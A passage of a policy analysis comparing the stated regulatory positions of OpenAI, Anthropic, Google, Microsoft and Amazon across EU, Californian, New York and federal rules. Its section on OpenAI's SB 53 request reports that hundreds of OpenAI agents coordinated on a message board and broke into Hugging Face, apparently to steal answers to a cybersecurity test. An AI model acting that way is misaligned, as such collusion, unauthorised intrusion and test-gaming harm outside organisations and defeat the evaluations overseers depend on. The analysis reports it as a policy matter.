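The committee is not entirely separate from OpenAI, though. Brockman helps to run the company, and Lehane, who signed its submissions to both governments, reportedly helped set up the committee. Politicians deciding whether to cross OpenAI may not care who gave the money. This is a reason to be cautious about OpenAI's stated support for state laws, but the classifications below do not rely on it.

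### The request to strengthen SB 53

On 21 August 2026 OpenAI asked California to make SB 53 stricter. In a LinkedIn post quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, the company said the law should require developers to monitor frontier models "under training or evaluation" for conduct that could get past another organisation's security and compromise its confidential information. OpenAI also wanted stronger cybersecurity throughout a model's development, to stop models from circumventing their developer's own controls. According to The Next Web, it was the first major AI lab to call for changes to the law.

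The request described almost exactly what OpenAI's agents had just done to Hugging Face, apparently to steal the answers to a cybersecurity test they were taking. Mission Local reports that around 1,200 agents found a message board where they could communicate, and that 700 joined the attack. At a hearing on 10 August, an official from the Governor's Office of Emergency Services said the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. Nobody had died or been injured, and the law's rule on deceptive models has an exception for certain tests.

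Wiener believes that SB 1047, the earlier bill that OpenAI opposed, would have covered the hack. The hack also exposed a weakness in OpenAI's 2025 proposal. If California had accepted a signature on the Code as sufficient, it would have depended on the AI Office to oversee OpenAI, and the EU may have learned of the hack late.

On 9 September OpenAI went further. Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, called for mandatory national safety rules, including common requirements for testing, independent assessment and incident reporting. Until Congress acted, he wrote, states should "fill the vacuum and raise the bar". He said OpenAI supported independent audits in a Massachusetts bill, and he endorsed four California bills:

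- SB 813, on designating independent organisations to assess AI risks
- AB 1405, on standards for AI auditors
- SB 1119, on protecting children who use companion chatbots
- AB 1864, on screening orders for synthetic genes

This position differs sharply from the March 2025 submission, which presented state safety laws as an advantage for China and proposed that cooperation with the federal government be optional. Lehane acknowledged part of the change, writing that OpenAI had not endorsed some of the four bills in the past and had reconsidered because of a recent jump in AI capabilities. That is reasonable, since OpenAI's own models had just broken into another firm, but it does not explain why the company had wanted an exemption from SB 53 a year earlier. Lehane did not mention the exemption when he listed SB 53 among the laws OpenAI had supported.

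The August request is unforced support, because it would have bound OpenAI to duties that no American law yet imposed. It is less certain how much the request shows about OpenAI's principles. California's attorney general was investigating the hack, so OpenAI had a strong reason to look responsible. It had also begun tightening its own controls, at what it called "great cost and delays to frontier research" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). A law requiring the same controls would therefore have required few changes from OpenAI and more from its rivals.

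Darren Kimura, who runs a company that sells AI control systems, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that such rules could become a "moat" protecting OpenAI from smaller competitors, though he also thought the protections might be necessary. SB 53's revenue threshold weakens the moat argument, because extra duties above it would mostly affect companies like Google, Meta and Anthropic, which can afford them.

The timing also meant that OpenAI had less to lose by making the request. California's legislative session ended on 31 August, ten days after the request, which left very little time to amend SB 53. The four bills Lehane endorsed had already passed the legislature, although Newsom could still have vetoed them. He signed SB 1119 the day after Lehane's post, and WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026) reports that SB 813 and AB 1405 also became law.

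Federal law will be a better test of OpenAI's support for binding rules. In June 2026 Lehane said OpenAI was pleased with a new executive order on voluntary reviews of AI models but would press President Trump for more, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). In September OpenAI joined the White House's voluntary commitments, only weeks after calling for mandatory rules. Joining them was compatible with that call, since Lehane had written that industry standards should complement binding ones. But he named no federal bill that OpenAI supported, saying only that the company expected to support legislation that "materially raises the safety bar". Backing a particular bill with binding duties while the bill could still fail would be much stronger evidence than anything OpenAI did in 2025.

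### Copyright and training data

OpenAI signed the Code's Copyright chapter four months after telling the White House that the EU opt-out hindered innovation. The chapter also covers data collection in America, which is awkward for a company that had asked Washington to keep foreign copyright rules away from American firms. But EU law already required companies to respect opt-outs, and OpenAI also raised the issue of training data in Brussels, though only gently. It had told the White House that opt-outs make data less predictable, and a company can believe that and still obey them. Its much stronger claim about losing the AI race concerned the loss of fair use in the US, which the Code does not affect.

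In December 2025 a lawyer for OpenAI urged a panel of California legislators not to make developers tell copyright holders whether their works are in a model's training data, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Urges California Lawmakers To Drop Copyright Transparency* (2025). This position can't be compared directly with accepting Europe's rules on training data, because the AI Act requires a public summary of the data, which is much less demanding than answering individual rights holders about particular works.

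### Classifying the pairs

OpenAI's view of EU-style rules as a basis for state law is the hardest case. OpenAI reversed its argument if the March warning covered rules for general-purpose models, but not if it concerned only laws like Colorado's. In the first case, it told one audience that importing such rules would hurt innovation and another that it would help. OpenAI did not say which laws it meant, so the pair of statements counts as insufficient evidence, although it comes close to a reversal.

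OpenAI accepted safety frameworks and incident reporting in Europe but sought relief from them in California. A wish to avoid duplicate requirements does not explain the difference, because the proposed exemption would have covered companies that had only a CAISI agreement as well as those that follow the Code.

| Subject | Positions compared | Class |
|---|---|---|
| EU-style rules as a basis for state law | Criticised to the White House in March 2025; recommended the Code to Newsom in August 2025 | Insufficient evidence, close to argument reversal |
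| Safety frameworks and incident reporting, before SB 53 became law | Accepted in the Code; sought an exemption in California | Insufficient evidence |
| Safety frameworks and incident reporting, after SB 53 became law | Accepted in the Code; endorsed SB 53 and later asked for a stricter version | Consistent |
| Outside evaluation, in 2026 | Accepted in the Code; supported state bills on independent assessment | Consistent |
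| Government access to models for testing, in 2025 | Binding in the EU whether or not OpenAI signed; proposed as voluntary in the US | Explained difference |
| Copyright opt-outs | Accepted in the Code, with a mild complaint about training data; criticised to the White House | Explained difference |

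## Anthropic: support for transparency rules, with different emphasis for each audience

In 2025 Anthropic signed the whole EU Code and asked for binding rules in the US, first from Congress and then from California. This makes it the clearest exception to the idea that developers accepted regulation in Europe because they had to and resisted it at home. However, the US rules it wanted were mostly about disclosure and required less of developers than the Code does. It pressed for them least when it wrote to the White House in March.

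### The White House submission

In its 6 March 2025 submission on the AI Action Plan, Anthropic (2025) predicted that AI systems matching Nobel Prize winners in most fields could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027. It presented its requests as ways to strengthen national security and American prosperity.

Anthropic's requests on energy and government purchasing were deregulatory. It wanted 50 gigawatts of new power for the AI industry by 2027, and asked the government to speed up permits for data centres, power plants and transmission lines. It also wanted the administration to remove regulatory and procedural barriers to using AI in federal agencies. These changes would make AI cheaper to build and easier to sell to the government, but they are unrelated to the safety duties in the Code.

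Anthropic asked for stricter export controls. It wanted the government to restrict the H20, a chip that Nvidia designed for sale to China, and to review more of the smaller chip orders that countries could place without a licence. Jones (2025), in *Anthropic looks to chip and energy strength to secure American AI dominance*, noted that this put the company at odds with Microsoft and Nvidia. The request is poor evidence that Anthropic was willing to be regulated itself, because the burden would fall mainly on chipmakers and their foreign customers, some of whom compete with Anthropic.

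The request on testing is better evidence. Anthropic asked the administration to keep the AI Safety Institute, develop national security tests, and give government testers classified computing facilities and expert staff. It wrote that "developers like Anthropic should be required to test their systems" for critical national security risks if there was evidence that AI posed them. The government first had to be able to gather and judge that evidence.

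Anthropic itself supplied some of the evidence, reporting that its newest model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, showed "concerning improvements" in its capacity to support aspects of biological weapons development, and that the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 had answered most of Anthropic's questions about such weapons. It did not say whether this evidence justified a requirement, or what evidence would, so the condition could have postponed a rule indefinitely. Even so, Anthropic went further than OpenAI, which a week later proposed that cooperation with the government be purely voluntary. As Jones pointed out, a testing rule would have changed little for Anthropic, which had already let the US and British governments test a model.

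Anthropic's requests on AI lab security fell somewhere in between. It asked for new technical standards, faster security clearances and intelligence sharing. It also wanted the government to write security requirements into federal contracts, which would bind only companies that wanted federal business.

Anthropic addressed disclosure last, in its conclusion, where it urged the administration to "encourage" companies to share more about how they develop, test and secure their models, and to move towards a common standard. Disclosure was not one of the six points in Anthropic's website summary of the submission. The company also did not mention EU rules, state AI laws, preemption or copyright, all of which OpenAI discussed at length.

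In the same month, California's expert group on frontier AI published a draft report. Anthropic praised its emphasis on transparency, which it called potentially "low-cost, high-impact". In its submission to the White House, Anthropic treated transparency as an afterthought. This was a difference of emphasis, since Anthropic did not tell the White House that disclosure was harmful or unnecessary. But the submission gave little sign that Anthropic would soon be campaigning for disclosure laws.

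### Opposing the moratorium

Anthropic became more forthright when Congress considered a bill that would bar states from enforcing AI laws. In *Anthropic emerges as an adversary to Trump's big bill*, Albergotti (2025) reported on 30 May that the company was lobbying members of Congress to vote against the bill. The lobbying had angered White House staff, who also complained that Anthropic had hired former Biden officials. Anthropic declined to comment.

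Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in the *New York Times* on 5 June that AI was "advancing too head-spinningly fast" for a ten-year freeze on state AI laws (quoted in Fortune, 2025). According to CryptoSlate's *Anthropic CEO calls for AI transparency*, he wanted a federal transparency standard instead, with narrow state rules that would give way to it once it existed. He therefore objected to blocking state laws without a federal rule in their place, not to preemption itself.

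Reason's *This AI Company Wants Washington To Keep Its Competitors Off the Market* collected objections to his argument. Matthew Mittelsteadt of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, supported national transparency rules but thought that fifty state versions would be burdensome and could make models harder to understand. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute argued that the leading state proposals went well beyond transparency to include audits, liability and criminal penalties. He saw the real choice as one between those proposals and a federal law requiring only transparency.

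Chilson was right that defeating the moratorium would leave states free to pass laws Amodei might dislike. But the moratorium before Congress included no federal transparency rule, so Amodei's preferred alternative was not available.

*AI companies' policy advocacy (Sep 2025)*, a critical survey of the companies' public statements, lists Anthropic as the only American frontier developer to oppose preemption. The survey is critical of Anthropic too, and says the company "basically opposes regulation that goes beyond transparency".

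### Three statements in July

On 7 July, six days after the Senate struck the moratorium, Anthropic published *The need for transparency in Frontier AI* (2025), which proposed rules that a state, the federal government or an international body could adopt. The largest developers would have to publish a framework for managing severe risks, certify that they were following it, and publish a system card with each new model. Lying about compliance would be illegal, which Anthropic said would allow existing whistleblower protections to apply.

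Anthropic wanted the requirements to be "lightweight and flexible", and warned that rigid government standards would be counterproductive because methods for evaluating models go out of date within months. Axios' *Anthropic proposes transparency policy framework* (2025) called this a light-touch approach, which seems fair, since the proposal would not have required developers to report incidents, hire outside evaluators, meet a minimum standard of security or hold back a dangerous model.

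Later that month Anthropic announced that it would sign the Code, which contains all four. It praised the Code for advancing "transparency, safety and accountability" and described the safety frameworks the Code requires as building on its own Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how the company manages severe risks. It also asked for flexibility, as it had in the US, and reused a phrase from the July proposal about "preserving private sector agility to deliver AI's transformative potential".

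Anthropic warned against rigid government standards and, within weeks, signed a code with a security standard and a default of 20 business days for most outside tests. This is awkward, but the two positions do not flatly contradict each other. Anthropic presented the Code as an example of how "flexible safety standards" can preserve innovation. "Flexible" is a fair description of the rules on acceptable risk and security measures, which leave signatories some choice, but a generous description of the rest.

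As an example of why rules should adapt, Anthropic told Europeans that it had recently revised its policy on which attackers its security measures must withstand. A company can use the freedom to revise its own policies to keep up with new evidence or to relax a commitment that has become inconvenient.

Anthropic's economic and security arguments varied with the audience. It told the White House that the right policies would keep America "dominant over China and our other adversaries". It told Europeans that AI could add more than a trillion euros a year to the EU economy, and mentioned neither China nor national security. Each argument appealed to the audience's own interests, as sales pitches usually do, and the difference is weak evidence of which rules Anthropic wanted.

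Anthropic made a third statement on 23 July, when the White House published its Action Plan. It praised the plan's approach to energy permitting, government purchasing and CAISI, and welcomed a search for federal regulations that hold back AI innovation. But it called basic transparency requirements "essential", said it would have liked the plan to do more about them, and criticised the administration for allowing H20 exports to China again. It shared the administration's worry about a patchwork of state laws and preferred a single national standard, but opposed any attempt to stop states from acting if the federal government did not.

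This response helps to explain the weak language in March. Anthropic had then asked the Trump administration only to "encourage" disclosure, but by July it was telling the same administration that developers should be "held to" publicly verifiable standards. The change therefore seems to owe more to timing than to audience. Perhaps the fight over the moratorium had pushed Anthropic to say what it wanted instead, or the moratorium's defeat had made a transparency law look achievable.

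### The endorsement of SB 53

Anthropic endorsed SB 53 on 8 September, three weeks before Newsom signed it. According to KQED's *SF's Anthropic Backs California AI Safety Bill After Newsom Vetoed 1st Attempt*, no other large AI company had yet done so. Anthropic's support was voluntary, because no American law then required it to publish a safety framework or report incidents to a state.

The bill could also still have failed. The legislature was likely to approve it, since the state Senate had passed an earlier version 37 to 0 (California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, 2025). But Newsom had vetoed SB 1047 the year before, and OpenAI had just asked him for its exemption.

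Anthropic asked for a stronger law in return. It wanted developers to give more detail about their tests and safeguards, and regulators to have the power to update the rules. It also warned that the threshold of 10²⁶ operations might miss some powerful models. SB 53 already went beyond Anthropic's proposal by requiring incident reports, protecting whistleblowers directly and fining companies that break their own frameworks.

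The bill had become easier to support, though. Villpress' *Anthropic endorses California's AI safety bill, SB 53* reports that legislators had removed compulsory third-party audits earlier in September. Anthropic praised SB 53 for relying on disclosure instead of the "prescriptive technical mandates" that it said had plagued SB 1047. It had been much more hesitant about that stricter bill, first offering "support if amended" and then telling Newsom that the revised version's benefits probably outweighed its costs, but that it was not certain of this. The endorsement doesn't show whether Anthropic would have backed SB 53 with the audits still in it.

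Anthropic backed the state bill even though it repeated in the endorsement that it would rather have a federal law. It had also published the terms it wanted, which suggests that its preference for federal rules was not just a polite way of opposing state ones. A week later, according to Semafor's *Anthropic presses lawmakers on AI's economic impact* (2025), Amodei and Jack Clark, a co-founder who leads the company's policy work, were in Washington asking lawmakers and officials for export controls and for national transparency rules of the kind Anthropic had supported in Sacramento.

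### Criticism of New York's RAISE bill

Anthropic's treatment of New York's RAISE bill is the best evidence against calling the company a dependable supporter of state regulation. The legislature passed the bill on 12 June 2025, a week after Amodei defended states' right to legislate. Besides requiring disclosure, the bill barred developers from releasing any frontier model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, as Willkie's *New York State Senate passes RAISE Act to establish reporting requirements* (2025) explains.

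Clark criticised it on X, writing that key definitions were too broad or unclear, that a company might get no chance to correct a deficient safety plan before the state took action, and that 72 hours was too short a deadline for reporting loosely defined "safety incidents". He thought the state could impose multimillion-dollar fines for minor technical violations, which he called "a real risk to smaller companies". He added that state proposals should focus narrowly on transparency and that, ideally, there would be one rule for the whole country.

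Clark did not ask for a veto, and TechCrunch's *New York passes a bill to prevent AI-fueled disasters* reported that Anthropic had no official position on the bill. Transformer's *Tech's scared of the RAISE Act* reported that two trade groups, the Chamber of Progress and the Computer & Communications Industry Association, urged Governor Hochul to reject it. But Anthropic is the developer best known for supporting safety rules, so its criticism may have been more useful to opponents than another trade association's letter.

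Alex Bores, the bill's author, replied that the talk of smaller companies was misleading because the bill covered only companies spending more than $100 million on the computing power to train their models. Clark's point has some basis if "smaller" means smaller than Google. RAISE, unlike SB 53, would cover a young company that spent $100 million of its investors' money on training while earning almost nothing. But few people would think of such a company as a small business, and Clark did not say he meant companies like this.

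Bores also pointed out that New York's financial firms already report cyber incidents within 72 hours, and that RAISE required only a short initial report. The following month Anthropic accepted a Code with an even shorter deadline, two days, for reporting that a model had seriously disrupted critical infrastructure. Clark's objection therefore has to rest on the definition of a "safety incident", not on whether anyone could report so quickly. A company can usually tell within two days that a power grid has failed, but may need longer to decide whether a model's odd behaviour meets that definition. This is a fair reading, since Clark complained about the definition and the deadline together.

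The ban on deploying dangerous models is harder to assess for consistency. The Code has a similar rule but lets signatories set their own criteria for acceptable risk. Under New York's version, the attorney general could have sued a company over what counted as unreasonable risk. This difference might explain why a developer would accept one and resist the other. But Clark did not specifically discuss the ban, and his general preference for transparency would rule out both versions.

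Hochul signed the bill in December. Ha (2025), in *New York Governor Kathy Hochul signs RAISE Act to regulate AI safety*, reports that after tech industry lobbying, legislators agreed to scale it back the following year. It is unclear how much Clark's criticism contributed.

### Did the rules cost Anthropic anything?

Anthropic said that SB 53 would "formalize practices that Anthropic and many other frontier AI companies already follow". It already published its Responsible Scaling Policy and detailed system cards, and it had just accepted duties in Europe that were more demanding than those in SB 53. For Anthropic, the law mainly added legal risk, some reporting to the state and stronger rights for employees.

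The endorsement therefore does not show whether Anthropic would support a more demanding law, such as one that required it to delay a profitable model. But low costs cannot explain why Anthropic endorsed the bill and OpenAI did not, because OpenAI had much the same practices and had accepted the same Code.

A more hostile explanation is that Anthropic wanted to burden its competitors. In October 2025 David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, accused it of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", meaning that it was scaring governments into writing rules that would help it against its rivals. He also held it "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy" that he said was damaging start-ups (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). Sacks repeated the charge in August 2026, arguing that Anthropic wants rules that only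 it can easily comply with, which would eliminate start-ups and open-source models as competitors (Fortune, 2026, *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI*).

Amodei replied publicly to the accusation a week later (Nextgov, *Anthropic CEO defends support for AI regulations, alignment with Trump policies*, 2025). In *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership* (2025), he wrote that Anthropic had supported SB 53's $500 million revenue threshold and proposed an early version of it. He added that harming start-ups would make no sense because tens of thousands of them were Anthropic customers.

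The point about customers applies to start-ups that build products on Claude, but not to those that train their own frontier models, which are competitors. In July, Anthropic had also floated a revenue cutoff of around $100 million, which was less generous to small developers than the final threshold. Still, SB 53 would be a weak way to eliminate competitors, because it exempts both kinds of start-up until they are large, and most of the companies it covers, such as Google and Meta, can easily afford to publish a framework.

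Anthropic had a commercial reason to want the law and stated it openly. It wrote that without a legal requirement, developers might "dial back their own safety and disclosure programs in order to compete". A company that pays for safety work is better off if its rivals cannot save money by skipping it. The public may benefit too, so we cannot tell from this reason whether Anthropic cared more about safety or about its market position.

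Anthropic's positions also hurt it politically. Albergotti noted that most tech companies were courting the administration, while Anthropic was irritating officials in a government that was also its customer. (In July 2025 the Pentagon gave the company an agreement worth up to $200 million.) Albergotti suggested that the positions might help Anthropic recruit AI researchers, who might see it as more principled. Even with that possible benefit, a company that cared only about its immediate compliance costs would have kept quiet.

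Amodei devoted much of his reply to common ground with President Trump. He said that Anthropic had "publicly praised" the Action Plan, but left out the company's complaint that the plan did too little on transparency. He still supported SB 53, however. He also rejected the argument, which OpenAI had made in March, that state regulation would give China the lead, and said that selling advanced chips to China was the real danger. Anthropic had made a similar point about chips in its submission to the White House.

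### Classifying Anthropic's positions

| Subject | Positions compared | Class |
|---|---|---|
| Safety frameworks | Accepted in the Code; proposed for the US in July 2025 and endorsed in SB 53 | Consistent |
| Publishing safety documents | Accepted the Code's limited duty; sought a broader one in the US | Consistent |
| Incident reporting in SB 53 | Accepted in the Code; endorsed in California | Consistent |
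| Incident reporting in RAISE | Accepted deadlines as short as two days in the Code; criticised 72 hours in New York | Explained difference, because of the broader definition |
| Federal and state transparency rules | Preferred a federal standard; opposed the moratorium and endorsed SB 53 while there was none | Consistent |
| Government testing of models | Binding in the EU whether or not Anthropic signed; in the US, to be required if evidence showed critical risks | Explained difference |
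| Ban on deploying dangerous models | Accepted in the Code, by its own criteria; no specific position on the ban in RAISE | Insufficient evidence |
| Outside evaluation, in 2025 | Accepted in the Code; left out of its US proposal | Insufficient evidence |
| Copyright opt-outs | Accepted in the Code; not mentioned to the White House | Insufficient evidence |

Most of the differences within these pairs are in emphasis, and Anthropic did not reverse its argument in any of them. But the gaps on outside evaluation and dangerous models are substantive, because in 2025 Anthropic accepted duties in the EU that it did not ask the US to adopt.

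Anthropic later closed much of this gap. In a policy framework written mainly for the US government, Anthropic (2026) said in June 2026 that transparency alone was "not sufficient" and called for compulsory independent evaluation. It also wanted some way to block or deter the release of models that pose significant catastrophic risks, but gave governments several options without choosing one. The framework would require developers to report any theft of a model's weights within 15 days, even if nobody was hurt, a case that the Code covers but SB 53 does not.

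In the framework, Anthropic also set stricter conditions for preempting state laws. In 2025 Amodei had been willing to let a federal transparency standard replace state rules. Anthropic now wanted Congress to override state laws only if it passed a federal regime at least as strong as the framework's strictest measures, and only on the matters that regime covered.

The new position does not contradict the old one, since Anthropic had described its July 2025 proposal as an interim step that would help governments decide whether to go further. But the new position came a year after Clark told New York to stick to transparency. When he wrote that, the Code already required outside evaluation, at least in draft, and Anthropic signed the Code the following month.

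## Google, Microsoft and Amazon: signing rules while seeking lighter ones

Google told the White House in March 2025 that overly broad disclosure rules, of the kind the EU was considering, harmed security and innovation. In July it announced that it would sign the Code, but warned that the Code could threaten Europe's competitiveness. OpenAI and Anthropic had instead presented the Code as close to their existing practice. Microsoft and Amazon also signed, but said much less about comparable American rules.

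### What Google asked of the White House

Google complained in its twelve-page submission of 13 March, *Response to the National Science Foundation’s and Office of Science & Technology* (2025), that policymakers had paid "disproportionate attention to the risks" of AI and often ignored the harm misguided regulation can do. Like OpenAI, which wrote on the same day, Google asked the federal government to preempt state laws on frontier models and replace them with a "unified national framework" focused on national security. But Google did not say whether this framework would impose any binding duties on developers, and the federal evaluations it described were voluntary.

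For uses of AI, Google wanted regulators to rely on the existing rules for each sector and intervene directly "only where demonstrably necessary". It also thought technical standards were often better than thresholds written into law, because standards keep up better with the technology. This fits its position in October, when it asked Brussels to raise the AI Act's compute threshold.

Google criticised Europe most clearly over disclosure. It favoured model cards (documents much like system cards) and technical reports, which it said were already an industry norm. It asked the US government to oppose mandatory disclosures that would reveal trade secrets, help competitors copy products or show attackers how to get around a model's safeguards. Google said overly broad requirements, "as contemplated in the EU and other jurisdictions", did harm "while providing little public benefit".

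Google did support some documentation, though. It wrote that developers should give companies that deploy their models the information those companies need to comply with regulations, such as how the developer trained the model. The Code's Transparency chapter contains a similar duty, so Google's positions in the EU and the US were consistent on this narrower point.

Google also argued that governments should generally not impose "regulatory checkpoints" on the development of AI models. It said some foreign governments were seeking to impose undue burdens, often in ways that would mainly affect American companies. It asked the US to deter such measures through commercial diplomacy, and to promote American approaches in trade agreements and at the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. Google's short public summary of the submission mentioned "restrictive foreign AI barriers" but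 not the EU or disclosure.

### Testing a model once

Google's most original proposal was an international norm of "home government" testing, which it called "test once, run everywhere". A developer whose model had capabilities critical to national security would work with its own government to test them. Other countries would agree to accept the results and let the developer into their markets without running government tests of their own.

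Suppose Google has a new model that is unusually good at finding flaws in software. CAISI tests it, drawing on classified knowledge of real attacks, and the US government shares the result with France and Japan. Both countries could still apply their other laws to the model, but neither would run its own test before Google could sell it there.

There is a good case for this arrangement. Few governments have the expertise to test models, and a model's ability to help build a biological weapon does not depend on the country it is used in. Repeating the same tests in thirty countries would delay releases and occupy safety staff without finding much. The arrangement could also give developers a reason to take a voluntary test, because a developer that skipped it would presumably have to satisfy each foreign government separately.

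The proposal's main weakness is that governments have conflicting interests when they test their own companies' models. An administration that wants American AI to dominate the world may be reluctant to fail an American model, and countries that accepted its test results would bear part of any harm. Google limited the proposal to "aligned countries", so the US would not have to decide whether to accept a Chinese test of a Chinese model, but allies can also disagree about how much risk is acceptable.

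The proposal would replace only part of the EU's system. Neither the AI Act nor the Code makes developers wait for the AI Office to approve a general-purpose model. A national security test would also probably miss some risks that the Code covers, such as harmful manipulation. The proposal does conflict with the AI Office's power to demand access to a model and test it, which the EU would presumably have to limit for any risk the US had already tested.

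OpenAI relied on a similar idea in its August letter to Newsom. It wanted California to defer to the EU or the US federal government, while Google wanted other countries to defer to a developer's home government. Either arrangement would save developers duplicate work but leave fewer authorities able to catch a mistake.

Events in 2026 made it harder to win support abroad for Google's idea. In June the Commerce Department used export-control law to force Anthropic to withdraw two models worldwide, citing a cybersecurity risk, and weeks later officials pressed OpenAI to restrict early access to one of its models. Both restrictions had eased by early July. *Microsoft's Brad Smith on Washington's AI policy* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the two companies faced different processes and that the government had published no standard for either. European politicians treated the episode as a warning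 about relying on American technology. A foreign government that does not know what the US tests for has little reason to accept a US test in place of its own. But the episode also showed that the US would act against a leading American developer, which partly answers the worry about mixed motives.

### Signing with reservations

The day after the Commission published the Code, Google had not decided whether to sign, according to Agence Europe's *Following publication of code of practice on AI models, sector’s major players*. Google later wrote that it was signing "with the hope that this Code, as applied," would give Europeans access to secure, first-rate AI tools. It remained concerned that the AI Act and the Code could slow AI in Europe, citing departures from EU copyright law, steps that slow approvals, and requirements that expose trade secrets.

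In July, Google repeated, in milder form, the complaint about trade secrets it had made to the White House in March. In March it said that broad disclosure requirements do harm, and in July that exposing trade secrets "could chill" development in Europe. It also left out the argument about helping attackers. Google may have softened its tone for a European audience, but the Code had also changed since the March draft, and Google thought the final version was better.

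The complaint is fairly weak when applied to the final Code, because signatories send most of the sensitive material to the AI Office in confidence. The concern still has some basis, since a regulator can leak secrets and developers must also share some information with the companies that build on their models.

The complaint about approvals is harder to interpret, because no EU authority approves these models before release. Google may have meant its own internal approvals, which the Code can slow by requiring a risk assessment and outside tests first.

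Despite its reservations, Google was a full signatory, with the same commitments as Anthropic, which had praised the Code. The reservations do make clear that Google regarded signing as a way to comply with the law, not as an endorsement of it. Someone can consistently oppose a tax and pay it, unless she praises the tax to the tax office and tells her friends it is ruinous. Google complained to both European and American audiences, so signing was consistent with its opposition. Its complaints in Brussels also suggest that it had not invented its objections to please the Trump administration.

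A company gives up little by stating reservations when it signs. It still gets the advantages of signing and can keep arguing for a lighter law, as Google did when it asked the EU to narrow its copyright duties three months later. Google's reservations are therefore good evidence of what it wanted, but they do not show how fully it has complied.

Google's request that Washington resist foreign rules is harder to reconcile with its position in the EU. In March it asked the US government to deter restrictive measures abroad. The US Mission to the EU then wrote to the Commission, urging it not to adopt the Code. In July Google promised to work with the AI Office to keep the Code "proportionate". The Mission's letter was the sort of help Google had asked for, although Google's request had not named the Code and there is no evidence that Google prompted the letter.

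Even so, the cost-minimising developer in the invented example would have done the same, since a developer that wants low costs has reason both to lobby against a rule and to comply with it in the cheapest way. But the request does make it implausible that Google's signature showed support for the Code.

Europeans could object to the request on other grounds, because Google was asking a foreign government to put pressure on governments that adopted rules like the AI Act, which European legislators had passed. This objection concerns who should decide European law. It would be relevant to Google's consistency only if the company had told Brussels that it welcomed the rules, but Google had said that it was worried about them.

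### Microsoft: friendlier to rules, but rarely specific

Microsoft had once gone further than Google in supporting American regulation. In September 2023 its president, Brad Smith, told a Senate subcommittee that a legislative framework by Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley was "a strong and positive step" (Microsoft, *Developing and deploying AI responsibly*, 2023). The framework included licensing for developers of advanced models. Microsoft gave this support voluntarily, although a framework is further from becoming law than a bill awaiting a governor's signature.

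In its March 2025 submission to the White House, Microsoft focused mostly on priorities other than lighter AI rules. Axios (2025), which saw a summary, lists faster permits for data centres and energy projects, a stronger electric grid, worker training and access to data. Microsoft also supported the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department agency that houses CAISI, and the CREATE AI Act, a bill to give researchers access to computing power. PYMNTS's *What Amazon, Meta, Uber, Anthropic and Others Want* adds that it supported laws against deepfake fraud. According to Obsolete's *Inside Tech's Risky Gamble to Kill State AI Regulations for a Decade*, Microsoft did not mention preemption.

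Microsoft wanted lighter export controls. Fortune (2025) reported that the company wanted more countries in the top tier of a Biden-era rule on AI chip exports, and more money to enforce the rule's security requirements for data centres. In May, Smith asked senators to remove the rule's limits on how many chips some countries could buy but keep its security standards. The Code does not cover chip exports, so these requests do not conflict with signing it.

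At the same hearing, Senator Maria Cantwell asked four executives whether the US needed NIST to set standards. According to the U.S. Senate's *Senate Hearing 119-143*, OpenAI's Sam Altman said he did not think so, though it could be helpful, and Smith said yes. Lima-Strong (2025), in *Transcript*, described all four as urging a hands-off approach. Smith's answer is broadly consistent with that description, because NIST's standards are generally voluntary.

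Smith also differed from Google on foreign markets. In his written testimony, he said that countries would use American AI only if they could trust it, so American companies had to act responsibly and in a way "that meets local needs". He did not say whether local needs included compliance with local regulation, such as the EU's AI Act.

On 18 July, the day Meta refused to sign the Code, Smith said that Microsoft would probably sign but still had to read the documents. He said the company's goal was "to find a way to be supportive" and welcomed the AI Office's direct engagement with industry (Foo, 2025, *Microsoft likely to sign EU AI code of practice, Meta rebuffs guidelines*). He raised none of Google's objections, although Microsoft had lobbied to soften earlier drafts. The final text may have satisfied the company, but Smith had not finished reading it, so his remarks are better evidence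 of goodwill towards the AI Office than of Microsoft's view of any requirement.

A year later Smith criticized Washington more for having too few rules than for having too many. After the government's action against Anthropic's models, he told Nolan that the US had "regulation without transparent or complete rules", and that businesses could not plan without rules. He thought frontier models should be assessed before release, and that the government lacked the tools to regulate them properly.

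This resembles the Commission's case for the Code, which also promised companies predictability. It suggests that Microsoft was fairly comfortable with rules in both places. But Smith did not endorse a particular bill, and rules can be clear enough for a company to plan around while still being lenient.

### Amazon: a signature and a few general statements

Amazon's White House submission, as PYMNTS summarises it, covered nuclear power and transmission lines, access to chips, training and federal agencies' use of AI. Amazon also wanted the US to lead efforts to make countries' AI rules compatible through international standards. Obsolete reports that Amazon complained of a "growing patchwork of approaches to AI regulation" but did not explicitly ask for preemption.

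Amazon had already made this complaint in a 2024 statement, saying that the federal government was "the appropriate lead on AI" and should adopt a balanced policy to avoid a patchwork of state rules. It added that such regulation, "if done right", would increase healthy competition.

Amazon's chief security officer, Steve Schmidt, was much less positive about regulation on 10 June 2025. Bloomberg Law's *Amazon Security Chief Urges Hands-Off Approach to AI Regulation* (2025) quotes him as saying that regulation of any kind "tends to retard progress", and reports that Amazon preferred to let industry, driven by its customers, work out the right standards. Seven weeks later Amazon was a full signatory of a Code that the Commission's independent experts had written. Still, Amazon can comply with a rule it thinks slows progress. Schmidt's remark is also barely compatible with the 2024 statement,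 because something that tends to slow progress may sometimes do good.

In response to the White House's Action Plan in July, Amazon said it was working "at the state and federal level to establish consistent standards". Those standards could mean a federal law that overrides state laws, similar laws in every state, or voluntary standards.

Amazon's signature is much firmer evidence than any of these statements, but it shows only how Amazon chose to comply.

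### The moratorium and SB 53

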